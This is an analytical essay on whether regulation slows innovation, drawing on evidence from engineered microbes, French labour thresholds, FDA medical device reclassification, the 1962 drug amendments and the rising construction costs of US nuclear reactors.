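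Microbes that fall outside TSCA help separate these explanations. Pivot Bio avoided the law by rearranging genes within a single organism, and farmers now spread its nitrogen-fixing bacteria over millions of acres a year. ZBiotics sells a drink containing bacteria with genes from another genus under the FDA's more permissive food rules. Engineered pesticides have also reached the market. *Regulatory review and governance gaps for genetically engineered microbes* notes that EPA requires health data before it registers them. Pesticide makers therefore also faced demanding rules, but they had an established route to approval and customers ready to pay.

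Comparisons between countries are less helpful. McCarty says that Israel usually decides on a release within a few months, but his example is a single desert trial of explosive-sensing microbes, which is too little evidence to draw conclusions about an industry. *From domination to partnership* finds no release of engineered bacteria for cleanup in Europe since the late 1990s, and attributes this to missing field data and public fear as well as regulation.

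TSCA probably deterred some outdoor products, particularly from small developers who needed genes from another genus. But a cleanup industry would have struggled even without it, and no one knows how many products it deterred.

Some critics think American rules are too weak. *Genetically Modified Microorganisms* objects that manufacturers need only give EPA 90 days' notice before selling an intergeneric microbe. A release in Soviet Estonia gives some reason for caution. After a mine fire there in 1988, researchers put engineered bacteria into the polluted water, and phenol levels fell by more than half within days. By 1994 the added genes had spread to native bacteria, and researchers told GAO in 2023 that the genes were still there. Nobody has reported harm from them, and they may still be breaking down phenol, but removing them would have been difficult.

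### Standards that force new technology

A strict rule can make firms invent something they would otherwise have put off. The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991, and in more detail with Claas van der Linde in 1995, that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovation that can offset part or all of the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. The weak version is only that rules stimulate some innovation. The strong version is that the gains exceed the compliance cost, so regulated firms become more competitive.

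Pollution limits are the clearest example of how a rule can speed up innovation. A factory's waste often contains material it has paid for. A limit on emissions forces managers to find out where that material is being lost, and they may find a cheaper process. If other countries adopt the limit later, the firms that adapted first can sell factories there the equipment to meet it.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected in 1995 that if the cheaper process existed, a profit-seeking company should have looked for it without being forced. Porter's answer is that managers have limited time and overlook things. Another is that competitors can copy a discovery, so each firm does less research than would be best for the whole industry. Both answers are plausible, but neither implies that regulators usually know which changes to require. Engineers working on compliance also have less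 time for other projects, so patents for pollution control could rise while total innovation falls.

The design of a rule strongly affects innovation. A performance standard with a deadline several years away gives engineers room and time to experiment. ITIF finds that flexibility generally helps innovation, and that stricter rules require more radical changes, which carry more risk of failure. Firms may also innovate to avoid a narrow rule, as Pivot Bio did. That can produce a good product, but experts told GAO that TSCA encourages developers to use genes from the same genus even where other genes would be safer or work better.

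The weak version of the Porter hypothesis predicts more patents and new products in the regulated activity after a strict standard takes effect. The strong version also predicts that profits or productivity will rise. Either version could be true of emission limits and still tell us little about reactor licences, because Porter had in mind flexible standards rather than case-by-case permission.

### Approval that creates trust

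Buyers can't easily judge whether a drug works or an aircraft is safe. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they will pay only a price that reflects average quality, which can drive out sellers whose better products cost more to make. A credible approval lets those sellers prove their products' quality.

Without agreed tests for cleanup microbes, each developer would design its own, and GAO's experts said customers would struggle to compare the results. Lantern Bioworks had a similar problem with a bacterium meant to prevent tooth decay. The company avoided the FDA's drug approval process by selling the product as a cosmetic, but it also gave up the evidence that approval would have provided.

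In *More than Mere Deadweight* (2023), the political scientist Konrad Posch disputes the common belief that regulation can only get in the way. He treats electronic health records as a case in which regulators sped up adoption. But the American programme also paid doctors and hospitals to use certified systems, so much of the adoption was probably due to the subsidies.

If approval creates trust, a product's sales should rise after it is approved, especially if the firm is new and has no reputation. A rule could therefore help small companies by making buyers trust their products, even though complying with it costs them money. Private organisations can create this trust too. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, has tested electrical products since the 1890s.

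### Accidents that close a market

One company's accident can ruin business for its competitors. Because the company doesn't pay for their losses, it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. A safety rule can correct this, and even a costly rule may leave the industry larger in the long run.

Suppose that an unregulated industry has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that shuts it down, and that a rule cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent. The industry's chance of lasting 30 years is then

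without the rule: 0.98^30 ≈ 55 per cent

with the rule: 0.995^30 ≈ 86 per cent

These numbers are invented, but they show that a small yearly risk can matter a great deal in an industry that takes decades to recover its investment. If this effect is important, a serious accident should reduce orders even for firms that had nothing to do with it, and fields with effective safety rules should have fewer such collapses in orders. A rule that adds delay without making accidents less likely does not provide this benefit.

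After the Fukushima accident, nuclear power fell from 30 per cent of Japan's electricity to zero in 14 months. Thierer blames the government's response more than the accident, and cites a study that attributes 1,280 deaths in cold weather to the higher electricity prices that followed. But governments are likely to overreact to nuclear accidents, which is a good reason to prevent them. Although Japan already required its reactors to have licences, a parliamentary inquiry in 2012 blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

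## What studies across industries find

Dangerous technologies attract more regulation, and engineers also develop them more carefully, so comparing reactors with software can't show how much the rules slowed reactors down. Economists instead compare similar firms or products that face different rules for reasons unrelated to their technology. The best studies of this kind cover French employers, medical devices and drugs. Most find that rules reduce innovation, but estimates of the reduction range from a few per cent to more than half.

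### French firms just below 50 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) tests whether French rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees discourage invention. A firm that reaches that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many firms stop growing just short of 50 employees. The study followed 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 that had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data, and counted a firm as innovative if it had applied for a patent.

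The share of firms that patent rises with size, almost in a straight line, until just below 50 employees, where it drops. A firm with 48 employees has little reason to develop a product that would make it grow, because reaching 50 would bring extra obligations. Above 50 the share rises again, but less steeply. There is no such flattening in British or American data, where no comparable set of rules begins at 50.

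Firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, so a stricter test used 20,640 French manufacturers that export. It measured how they responded when foreign demand rose for reasons unrelated to the firm, such as a country it already sold to importing more. When a firm's market grows by 10 per cent, its patents normally rise by about 1.1 per cent. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, which is hard to explain without the threshold at 50 employees.

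To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. In their model,

slope above 50 ÷ slope below 50 = (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1))

where each slope is how steeply patenting rises with firm size, τ is the tax rate, and η describes how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. The measured ratio is 0.949. They take η = 1.5 from earlier research, which makes the exponent 2, so

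τ = 1 − √0.949 ≈ 2.6 per cent

According to the model, a tax of that size reduces innovation in the whole economy by 5.7 per cent and lowers annual growth from 1.72 to 1.62 per cent. About four-fifths of the loss in innovation comes from existing firms innovating less. In the working paper, Aghion and colleagues had estimated the total loss at 5.4 per cent.

The dip below 50 employees is solid evidence, but the 5.7 per cent figure is much less certain. The two slopes, 1.801 and 1.709, differ by 0.09, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.11, so the data are compatible with no loss at all or with a much larger one. Only half of the results in the economists' simulations fall between 1.0 and 10.5 per cent. The estimate also depends on η, ranging from 2.9 per cent at η = 2 to 9.2 per cent at η = 1.3. For exporting manufacturers alone, the economists estimate a loss of about 15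 per cent, and two different methods give nearly the same result.

The economists also sorted patents by how often later patents cited them, and found that the rules reduced only the less-cited, incremental ones. In the working paper, they argue that a company willing to take on the burden of crossing the 50-employee threshold wants an invention big enough to carry it well past that size. French labour law seems to have prevented many small improvements and few breakthroughs, whereas Thiel complains mostly about missing breakthroughs.

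Research on other labour laws is less consistent. Aghion and colleagues cite a Spanish reform that relaxed a similar size threshold and was followed by more innovation. But they also cite studies in which laws against dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because employees put more effort into a project when their employer can't threaten to fire them. A comparison of multinational companies found that job protection reduced radical innovation but didn't affect incremental innovation, the reverse of the French pattern.

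### Why labour rules are a poor guide to licensing

Suppose the French estimate is right. The effect on output after 50 years is

(1.016 ÷ 1.017)^50 ≈ 0.95

so output would be about 5 per cent lower than it would have been without the rules. That is a serious loss for a country, but it is tiny beside the gap between computer chips and a technology that improves by 2 per cent a year, which exceeds ten million-fold over the same period.

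Labour rules could not explain that gap, because they apply to software and physical engineering companies alike. A French software company with 50 employees needs a works council too. The French study is good evidence that rules can reduce innovation, but it does not compare the rules for computing with those for other fields.

Prior approval can do far more damage. A firm with 50 employees pays somewhat more and sells whatever it likes, while a firm that can't get a licence sells nothing. In the French model, a 2.6 per cent tax cuts innovation on each product by about 5 per cent. If a 50 per cent chance of refusal worked like a 50 per cent tax on expected profit, innovation would fall to

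(1 − 0.5)^2 = 25 per cent of its former level

The economists fitted their model to a small tax, so this only illustrates how steeply the losses could rise. Medical regulation provides actual evidence.

### Medical devices that moved to a lighter class

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence and full approval before sale, which costs a firm $75 million on average. For a Class II device, the maker usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which costs $24 million on average and delays the device by ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which may have had reason to exaggerate the burden.

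The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a lower class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes in those devices with changes over the same years in similar devices that were not moved. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and Rogers found no sign that they had been diverging beforehand. Firms also found the timing of the moves hard to predict. For instance, the FDA took nearly a decade to reclassify daily-wear soft contact lenses.

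| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up 140–337% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant with the preferred controls |
| New firms | Up 600% (FDA submissions) | Up 72% (patents) |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Down under most comparisons |

These are large effects, although the Class III results rest on only 12 types of device. The 600 per cent increase also starts from a very low base, since a typical device type attracted about one entirely new firm every ten years before reclassification and about seven afterwards. New product submissions jumped at once, probably because some firms had finished products waiting or were already selling them in Europe. Patents rose gradually, as one would expect if firms had started new research. The new patents also received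 two to three times as many citations, so firms weren't simply filing more trivial ones.

Submissions rose by roughly 850 per cent among firms with the least experience of FDA delays, compared with about 50 per cent among those with the most. This fits the idea that compliance costs keep out small firms first.

Devices moved from Class III to Class II still need prior approval, but of a cheaper kind. That change had a bigger effect than the move from Class II to Class I, which removed the approval requirement altogether. The cost of getting approval may therefore matter more than the requirement itself. Another possibility is that Class II devices, such as ventilator tubing, leave less to invent.

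After devices moved to Class I, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61 to 71 per cent relative to the controls. Rogers attributes the fall to lawsuits, arguing that FDA clearance had given manufacturers a legal defence and that losing it gave them more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was concentrated among large firms, which have more to lose in court, and did not appear after a 2015 reclassification of devices that had already lost the defence. For moves from Class III to Class II, the preferred estimate is an increase in hospitalisations, but it isn't precise enough to rule out chance.

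The FDA chose these devices because it thought lighter rules would be enough. All were established products, so the results cannot show what would happen if a regulator relaxed the rules for a new and poorly understood technology.

### The first product of its kind

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined medical device approvals from 1977 to 2007 and found that the first company to enter a category of high-risk device spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than the company that followed it. Those figures imply roughly 28 months for the first company and 21 for the second.

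She estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Few companies would abandon a very promising product over 7 per cent, but it penalizes going first, and small firms were less likely to do so. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was. Approval times fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines, so much of the problem seems to have been uncertainty about what the agency required, which a regulator can reduce without lowering its safety standard.

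But less testing isn't always better for innovation. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares the United States with the European Union, where private certification bodies approve medical devices and have historically required less evidence. In its economic model, the market would shut down without the information from required tests, because buyers would face too much risk. The paper estimates that American policy is close to the best balance between risk and access, and that more testing before sale could have raised the benefits to Europeans by 20 per cent. These figures depend on the model, but they support the argument that approval can create a market by helping buyers trust the products.

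Europe has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 model of one side effect, the loss of patent life during longer assessments. In that model, a three-year patent extension for Class III devices would increase development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent, though nobody has yet observed such an increase.

### The 1962 drug law

Drugs are Thiel's usual example of a regulated field, and economists have argued about their regulation for half a century. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The law also removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's review and gave the agency control over clinical trials.

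Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a chemical not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61 per cent. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments to US drug law, he built a model from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

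Peltzman's own data give some reason for doubt. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. His model attributes that earlier fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery that did not happen. He fitted the model to only 15 years of data, which is little support for a forecast covering most of a decade.

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, notes that the slowdown began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had similar slowdowns. Drug companies may also have become more cautious of their own accord after thalidomide. Gieringer wanted to replace mandatory approval with warnings to patients, so he had no motive to play down the law's harm. He still thought regulation had reduced the number of new drugs, and cited a 1981 study by Steven Wiggins, which estimated the reduction at 60 per cent from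 1970s data.

Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate the law's effect from causes that both countries shared. The United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71, a fall of 54 per cent relative to Britain. The two-year baseline is short, but the comparison may understate the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to satisfy the FDA. The law probably caused a substantial part of the decline, though Peltzman was too confident in attributing all of it to the law.

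A drop in the number of new drugs isn't necessarily a loss, since Congress meant to keep useless drugs off the market. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and that the net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases. Gieringer agreed that the costs probably outweighed the benefits, but objected that Peltzman's method inferred a drug's value from what people spent on it, even though worthless patent medicines had once sold very well.

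Some of the damage came from the approval process using up patent life. *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* (Hemphill and Sampat, 2025) gives the example of a 17-year patent issued in 1970 for a drug whose trials ended in 1975, which left only 12 years of protection. In 1984 Congress began extending patents by the time spent on FDA review and half the time spent on testing, up to a total of five years. These extensions could offset part of the loss from delay without weakening the tests. Drug companies depend on patents more than most industries do, so lost patent life is probably a smaller problem for aircraft and reactor makers.

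### Counting the words in regulations

Other researchers have tried to measure regulation across the whole economy from the text of the rules. The RegData dataset counts restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in the US Code of Federal Regulations and estimates which industries each passage applies to. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used it to study why American firms open and close, and American workers change jobs, less often than they used to. They found that the growth of federal regulation could not explain these declines.

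This is the strongest result against regulation as a general explanation, and it comes partly from Tabarrok, the critic of regulation who lamented that nobody has been able to buy the engineered microbes. Other economists used nearly the same data and found that regulation did discourage new firms. The two groups disagree mainly because they measured entrepreneurship differently.

Dynamism is also an indirect measure of innovation. A large company can invent a great deal while few firms open or close, and Tabarrok and Goldschlag say that the link between dynamism and growth is poorly understood. Word counts have a more basic flaw for testing Thiel's claim, because they measure the length of rules better than their severity. A ban on supersonic flight over land needs only a few lines, while a long set of reporting requirements may only take up some staff time. Word counts are likely to miss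 the effect of prior approval rules in particular.

Park, Wu and Funk (2024), in *Regulation and Innovation Revisited*, linked the text of federal regulations to patents, using data on 1,242 firms from 1994 to 2013. When restrictive rules exclude familiar components, engineers may be left with fewer options or may be pushed to look for new ones. Park and colleagues found that restrictiveness was associated with either more or less innovation, depending on how uncertain the rules were and on the type of invention. They write in their subtitle that restrictive environments "can promote destabilizing new technologies". This is compatible with the French finding that the harm did not extend to radical patents, although a correlation between rules and patents is weaker evidence than the French threshold.

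A single estimate of regulation's effect on innovation would not mean much. The Innovation Research Caucus's *Regulation and Innovation* (2025), a British review of the evidence, stresses that effects vary with firm size, market structure and sector.

### Tests of the Porter hypothesis

Environmental rules provide the best evidence that regulation can encourage innovation. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found in 1997 that when American manufacturing industries spent more on complying with environmental rules, they later spent more on research but did not obtain more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre got a clearer result in 2016 by comparing companies covered by the European Union's carbon market with similar companies outside it. They found that the market increased low-carbon patenting by up to 10 per cent without reducing other patents.

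These results support the weak version of the hypothesis, that rules stimulate some innovation. There is less support for the strong version, that regulated firms end up better off. In 2012 Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson estimated that stricter American air-quality rules had lowered productivity at polluting factories by about 4.8 per cent. Their measure leaves out the value of cleaner air, so the rules may still have been worthwhile.

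ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) concludes that no type of rule reliably makes firms innovate, though some conditions make innovation more likely. A carbon price is also the flexible kind of rule Porter had in mind, so the carbon-market result is weak evidence about the effects of licensing.

### Could effects this large explain the gap?

The medical studies find much larger effects than the French one. If a technology improves by 2 per cent a year under its present rules, and its improvement rate is proportional to innovation, removing a rule that prevents 60 per cent of innovation would raise that rate to 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 per cent a year. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap with computing, on a logarithmic scale, would close over 50 years on the same assumptions if computing doubles its performance every two years.

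| Effect borrowed from | Yearly improvement under lighter rules | Improvement after 50 years | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 2.0% | 2.7-fold | 0% |
| French labour rules, 5.7% loss | 2.1% | 2.9-fold | 0.4% |
| French exporting manufacturers, 15% loss | 2.4% | 3.2-fold | 1% |
| Medical devices, lowest estimate | 4.8% | 10-fold | 8% |
| US drugs in the 1970s, 60% loss | 5.0% | 11-fold | 9% |
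| Medical devices, highest estimate | 8.7% | 66-fold | 20% |

Even the largest effect would close only a fifth of the gap with computing, and the strong version of the regulation explanation is right only if regulation accounts for more than half. To close half the gap, these fields would have to improve by about 20 per cent a year, ten times their present rate, so regulation would have to be preventing about 90 per cent of innovation. A regulator that approved almost nothing could do that much harm, but only if the technology could otherwise improve that fast.

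Heavy prior approval could, however, explain why a field improves more slowly than it used to. If the technology's rate of improvement had slowed from 4 per cent a year to 2 per cent, rules that prevented half of all innovation would account for the entire slowdown. All three medical estimates are of more than half.

The calculation probably overstates how much regulation explains, because it assumes that twice as many patents or products would bring twice the yearly improvement. Engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the second hundred patents may bring less improvement than the first hundred.

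### What carries over to reactors and aircraft

Stern's finding about guidelines is probably the easiest to apply to other industries, because it concerns the regulator's behavior and depends little on the technology. A company with an unfamiliar reactor or aircraft has the same difficulty as the maker of a new kind of implant if the regulator hasn't decided what evidence to require. Published criteria should shorten approval in all three cases.

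The size of Rogers's effect is much harder to apply to reactors and airliners. Many small firms can design a catheter, and lighter rules let more of them enter the market. Few companies could finance a large reactor or an airliner under any rules, so new entrants would probably account for less of the response. But delay may do more damage to a reactor project than to a catheter. A company that has spent billions on construction pays interest every month it waits, while $75 million in approval costs would be a small part of its budget. The first difference would make the effect smaller and the second would make it larger, and we can't tell from the medical studies which matters more.

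The safety results are not a reliable guide for reactors and airliners. Rogers estimates that reclassification tends not to make devices more dangerous once they have been on the market for about 30 years (Class III to II) or 63 years (Class II to I). Light-water reactors and jet airliners are both older than that, but the FDA had picked devices with fairly low risks, and a faulty device usually injures one patient at a time. Rogers's explanation also depends on manufacturers being able to pay for the harm they cause. Small device makers responded less to the threat of lawsuits because they could go bankrupt instead, and a severe reactor accident could bankrupt even a large operator.

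Aircraft parts are more like the products Rogers studied than whole aircraft are. Many firms could make a cockpit instrument for small planes, and pilots could buy it without replacing the plane. If a regulator made approval of such instruments much cheaper, new products could plausibly increase as they did in Rogers's study. A new airliner is more like a reactor, because it requires years of spending before the first sale and a design fault can kill hundreds of people.

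## Nuclear power in the United States: what raised the cost

The cost of building American reactors fell until the late 1960s and then rose several-fold. It was already rising well before 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the accident made the problem worse. Safety rules were tightening during those years, but utilities were also ordering much larger reactors than anyone had built before, after early prices had led them to underestimate the true cost.

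### Construction costs from 1954 to the 1980s

Economists usually compare reactors by overnight construction cost, which is what a plant would cost if a utility could build it instantly and pay no interest. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the largest collection of these costs. It covers 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all reactors ever built, according to *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked.

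In their data, the cost per kilowatt of early American demonstration reactors fell by 81 per cent between 1954 and 1968, or about 11 per cent a year. For reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972, the cost rose by 187 per cent, or more than 23 per cent a year, according to Marginal Revolution. The years refer to the start of construction. All costs are in 2010 dollars, so general inflation does not explain the increase.

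Costs rose further for reactors that utilities had started before the accident and finished after it. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier reactors, and they took 2.2 times as long to build, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), which uses the same data. The most expensive of these reactors cost nearly $11,000 a kilowatt, compared with roughly $1,000 in the 1960s. But costs varied widely within this group. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build and cost $3,100 a kilowatt.

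*Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (2004), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, gives a separate estimate of about $1,500 a kilowatt for reactors begun in the 1960s and $4,000 for those begun in the early to mid-1970s, in 2002 dollars. In 2010 dollars, those figures are roughly $1,800 and $4,800. The increase is about 170 per cent, so the two sources broadly agree.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, criticised the dataset for using overnight cost, which leaves out interest. Interest is a large expense for a plant that takes ten years to build, and including it would make the later increase steeper. They also complained that nobody could check the data, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download. Some of their other criticisms concern French costs and don't affect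 the American figures.

Their most important objection is to the early American figures. The demonstration reactors had capacities of a couple of hundred megawatts at most, and Koomey and his colleagues doubt that their falling costs reveal much about the 1,000-megawatt reactors that followed. A simple calculation supports them. Engineers often assume that a plant's total cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. If so, a plant ten times as large has a cost per kilowatt of

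10^0.6 ÷ 10 ≈ 40 per cent of the smaller plant's

Shippingport, which began supplying electricity in Pennsylvania in 1957, had a capacity of 60 megawatts. Increasing capacity to 600 megawatts could have cut the cost per kilowatt by about 60 per cent even if engineers had learned nothing. Experience probably explains some of the 81 per cent fall, but much of it may have come from building larger reactors. Reactors could not keep growing tenfold.

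### Fixed-price contracts and larger reactors

In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse, the leading reactor makers, worried that utilities were adopting nuclear power too slowly. They began offering turnkey contracts, under which they built the whole plant for a fixed price and paid for any overrun. They set prices far below cost because they expected construction to get cheaper with practice. It did not, and together they lost more than $1 billion on about a dozen plants.

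The two companies stopped offering these contracts after about four years but kept their losses quiet. Utilities assumed the turnkey prices had been realistic and signed new contracts under which they paid the actual cost. According to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, they did not begin to understand their mistake until the early 1970s. EIA found that overnight costs and construction times exceeded the original estimates by 70 to 250 per cent.

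Cheap turnkey contracts explain why utilities ordered so many reactors and why the bills surprised them. They explain less of the 187 per cent increase because, as Devanney points out in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, Lovering and her colleagues estimated what the turnkey plants actually cost. He counts 14 of these plants in the data, all begun between 1965 and 1968, when costs were near their lowest. The makers never published their costs, so the lowest costs in the data depend partly on estimates. If those estimates are too low, costs fell less before 1968 and rose less afterwards than the data show.

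Reactors were also getting bigger quickly. The turnkey plants mostly had capacities of 600 to 800 megawatts, but utilities were soon ordering units of 1,000 megawatts or more, years before any American reactor of that size had operated. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes a rapid move from experimental reactors through subsidised demonstration plants to full-scale ones. A utility that ordered a large reactor in 1967 could not learn from problems with earlier ones of that size, because none had been completed.

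EIA lists five causes of the cost increase that earlier studies agreed on: changes that regulators required during construction, licensing problems, poor management of very large projects, overestimates of the savings from larger plants, and mistaken forecasts of how much capacity utilities would need. Only the first two are regulatory, but the agency doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed. The causes also made one another worse. For example, a large plant takes longer to build, so its owner is more likely to face a new rule before it is finished.

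### Calvert Cliffs and changes during construction

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the AEC for not properly carrying out the environmental assessments that the new National Environmental Policy Act required. In July 1971 a federal appeals court agreed and ruled that the AEC must write its own environmental impact statements instead of relying on the utility's, and must consider effects other than radiation.

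Licensing stopped for 18 months while the AEC rewrote its procedures. Pielke reports that the decision affected 88 reactors at various stages. Some owners had to change plants they were already building. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) compiles how long regulators took to review each construction permit application.

| Application | Average review time |
|---|---|
| Permit issued before the decision | 14 months |
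| Under review at the time of the decision | 40 months |
| Filed after the decision | 33 months |

Review times had already begun to rise in the late 1960s, so Benson doesn't attribute the whole increase to the court. The AEC later announced that it had cut the wait to 19 months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

Waiting for a construction permit adds little to overnight cost, because the utility has hardly started to build. Changing a half-built plant adds much more, since workers may have to tear out finished pipes or concrete. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new guidance to plants under construction. After long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, the AEC also tightened its requirements for emergency cooling systems and applied them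 even to reactors that already had licences.

The count of guides somewhat exaggerates how fast the rules grew. Benson notes that the AEC issued its first guides only in November 1970, that they were not binding, and that many of the early ones may have explained existing rules. Utilities were also partly to blame for the rework. They needed only a preliminary safety report to start building, and many started with incomplete designs.

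Costs began to rise with reactors begun in 1967 or 1968, but the cause may have come as late as 1971. Many reactors begun in 1968 were still under construction that year, so the Calvert Cliffs decision could have raised their cost. Three Mile Island can't be the original cause, because many of the more expensive reactors were running before the accident.

Some of the new rules responded to accidents. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through a room full of cables, and regulators later required better fire protection. The Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* accepts that such experience gives the rules some justification, but says that nobody knows whether they were worth their cost. These rules are a good example of the regulatory ratchet, in which safety requirements accumulate after incidents and seldom disappear. Regulators sometimes withdrew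 guides, but often because a binding regulation or an industry code had incorporated their contents.

Slower licensing may have made reactors safer. Benson compared reactors of similar design and age from 1984 to 2020 and found that a 1 per cent longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer reported safety incidents. He doesn't claim that the longer review caused the difference, and most of the incidents were minor. He also cites Linda Cohen's 1979 study of licensing hearings, in which officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections from the public. She concluded that licensing delays came mainly from the regulators' own doubts about safety.

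Federal law helped the industry as well. The Price-Anderson Act limited what a reactor owner would have to pay after an accident. The Department of Energy estimates, with great uncertainty, that by 2005 the limit had been worth at least as much as the Atomic Energy Commission spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972.

### "As low as reasonably achievable"

Jack Devanney blames one principle of radiation protection in particular. It rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation is harmful and that the harm is proportional to the dose:

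expected deaths = risk per sievert × dose in sieverts × number of people

A common estimate of the risk is a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert. Suppose that a million people each receive one thousandth of a sievert, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year. The model predicts

0.05 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 50 deaths

If such small doses are harmless, the correct number of deaths is zero. Public health studies can't settle the matter, because about 200,000 of those million people would die of cancer anyway, which would hide a small number of extra deaths. Estimates of deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident differ for the same reason. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* compares two of them. The estimate of 4,000 deaths covers only people in the most contaminated areas, while the estimate of at least 27,000 includes small doses across a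 much larger population.

If every dose of radiation does some harm, there is always a reason to consider reducing a plant's emissions further, even when they are below the legal limit. In 1970 the AEC told reactor operators to keep routine releases "as low as practicable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced it as regulator in 1975, changed this to "as low as reasonably achievable". Operators must go below the limit whenever they can do so at reasonable cost.

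Devanney argues that this principle lets costs rise to whatever the market will bear. If nuclear electricity is cheaper than electricity from coal, a utility can afford another safety measure, so a regulator can call the measure reasonable. Any saving from a better design then becomes a reason to demand more protection, so nuclear power can never be much cheaper than its competitors. When coal and oil prices rose in the 1970s, regulators could demand still more.

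The argument identifies a real weakness in the word "reasonably", but the NRC did not leave the word entirely open. In 1975 it adopted an interim value of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided among people living within 50 miles of a plant. (A person-rem is one hundredth of a sievert received by one person.) Equipment to reduce routine releases was worth adding only if it cost less than that. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the limit works out as

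$1,000 × 100 ÷ 0.05 = $2 million per death avoided

This limit did not depend on the price of coal, so if nuclear power had become cheaper, the rule for routine releases would not have required utilities to spend the savings.

Devanney's theory also implies that costs should stop rising once nuclear power is as expensive as its competitors. Costs rose well past that point, and utilities abandoned many reactors. He could reply that owners will accept much higher costs to finish a plant than to start one, because stopping wouldn't recover the money already spent. Suppose a finished plant would be worth $2 billion and its owner has already spent $1 billion. If new rules raise the cost of finishing it to $1.5 billion, the owner will still go ahead, and the plant will end up costing $2.5 billion. This could explain some of the extreme costs around 1980, but the same would happen with any rule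 that changed during construction, whether or not it concerned radiation doses.

Many of the most expensive changes involved emergency cooling, fire protection and quality checks, and were meant mainly to prevent accidents. The linear model probably influenced them indirectly, because it raises the estimated number of deaths from a large accident. But St. Lucie 2 was subject to the same dose principle as reactors that cost three times as much, and South Korea's reactors kept getting cheaper while the country applied it. Devanney's case against the growth of safety requirements in general is stronger than his case against this one principle.

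### Where the extra money went

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke the cost increase into parts in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They first found that, across 107 American reactors, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, a learning rate of −115 per cent.

The same study found that the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs that American utilities had built most, and among the cheapest for the fourth. Repeating a design was not enough to reduce costs, although plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways. However, an earlier study by Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar-Rangel found that standardisation lowered costs in the United States and France.

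Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in cost between 1976 and 1987. The other 28 per cent came from equipment, materials and the labour to install them.

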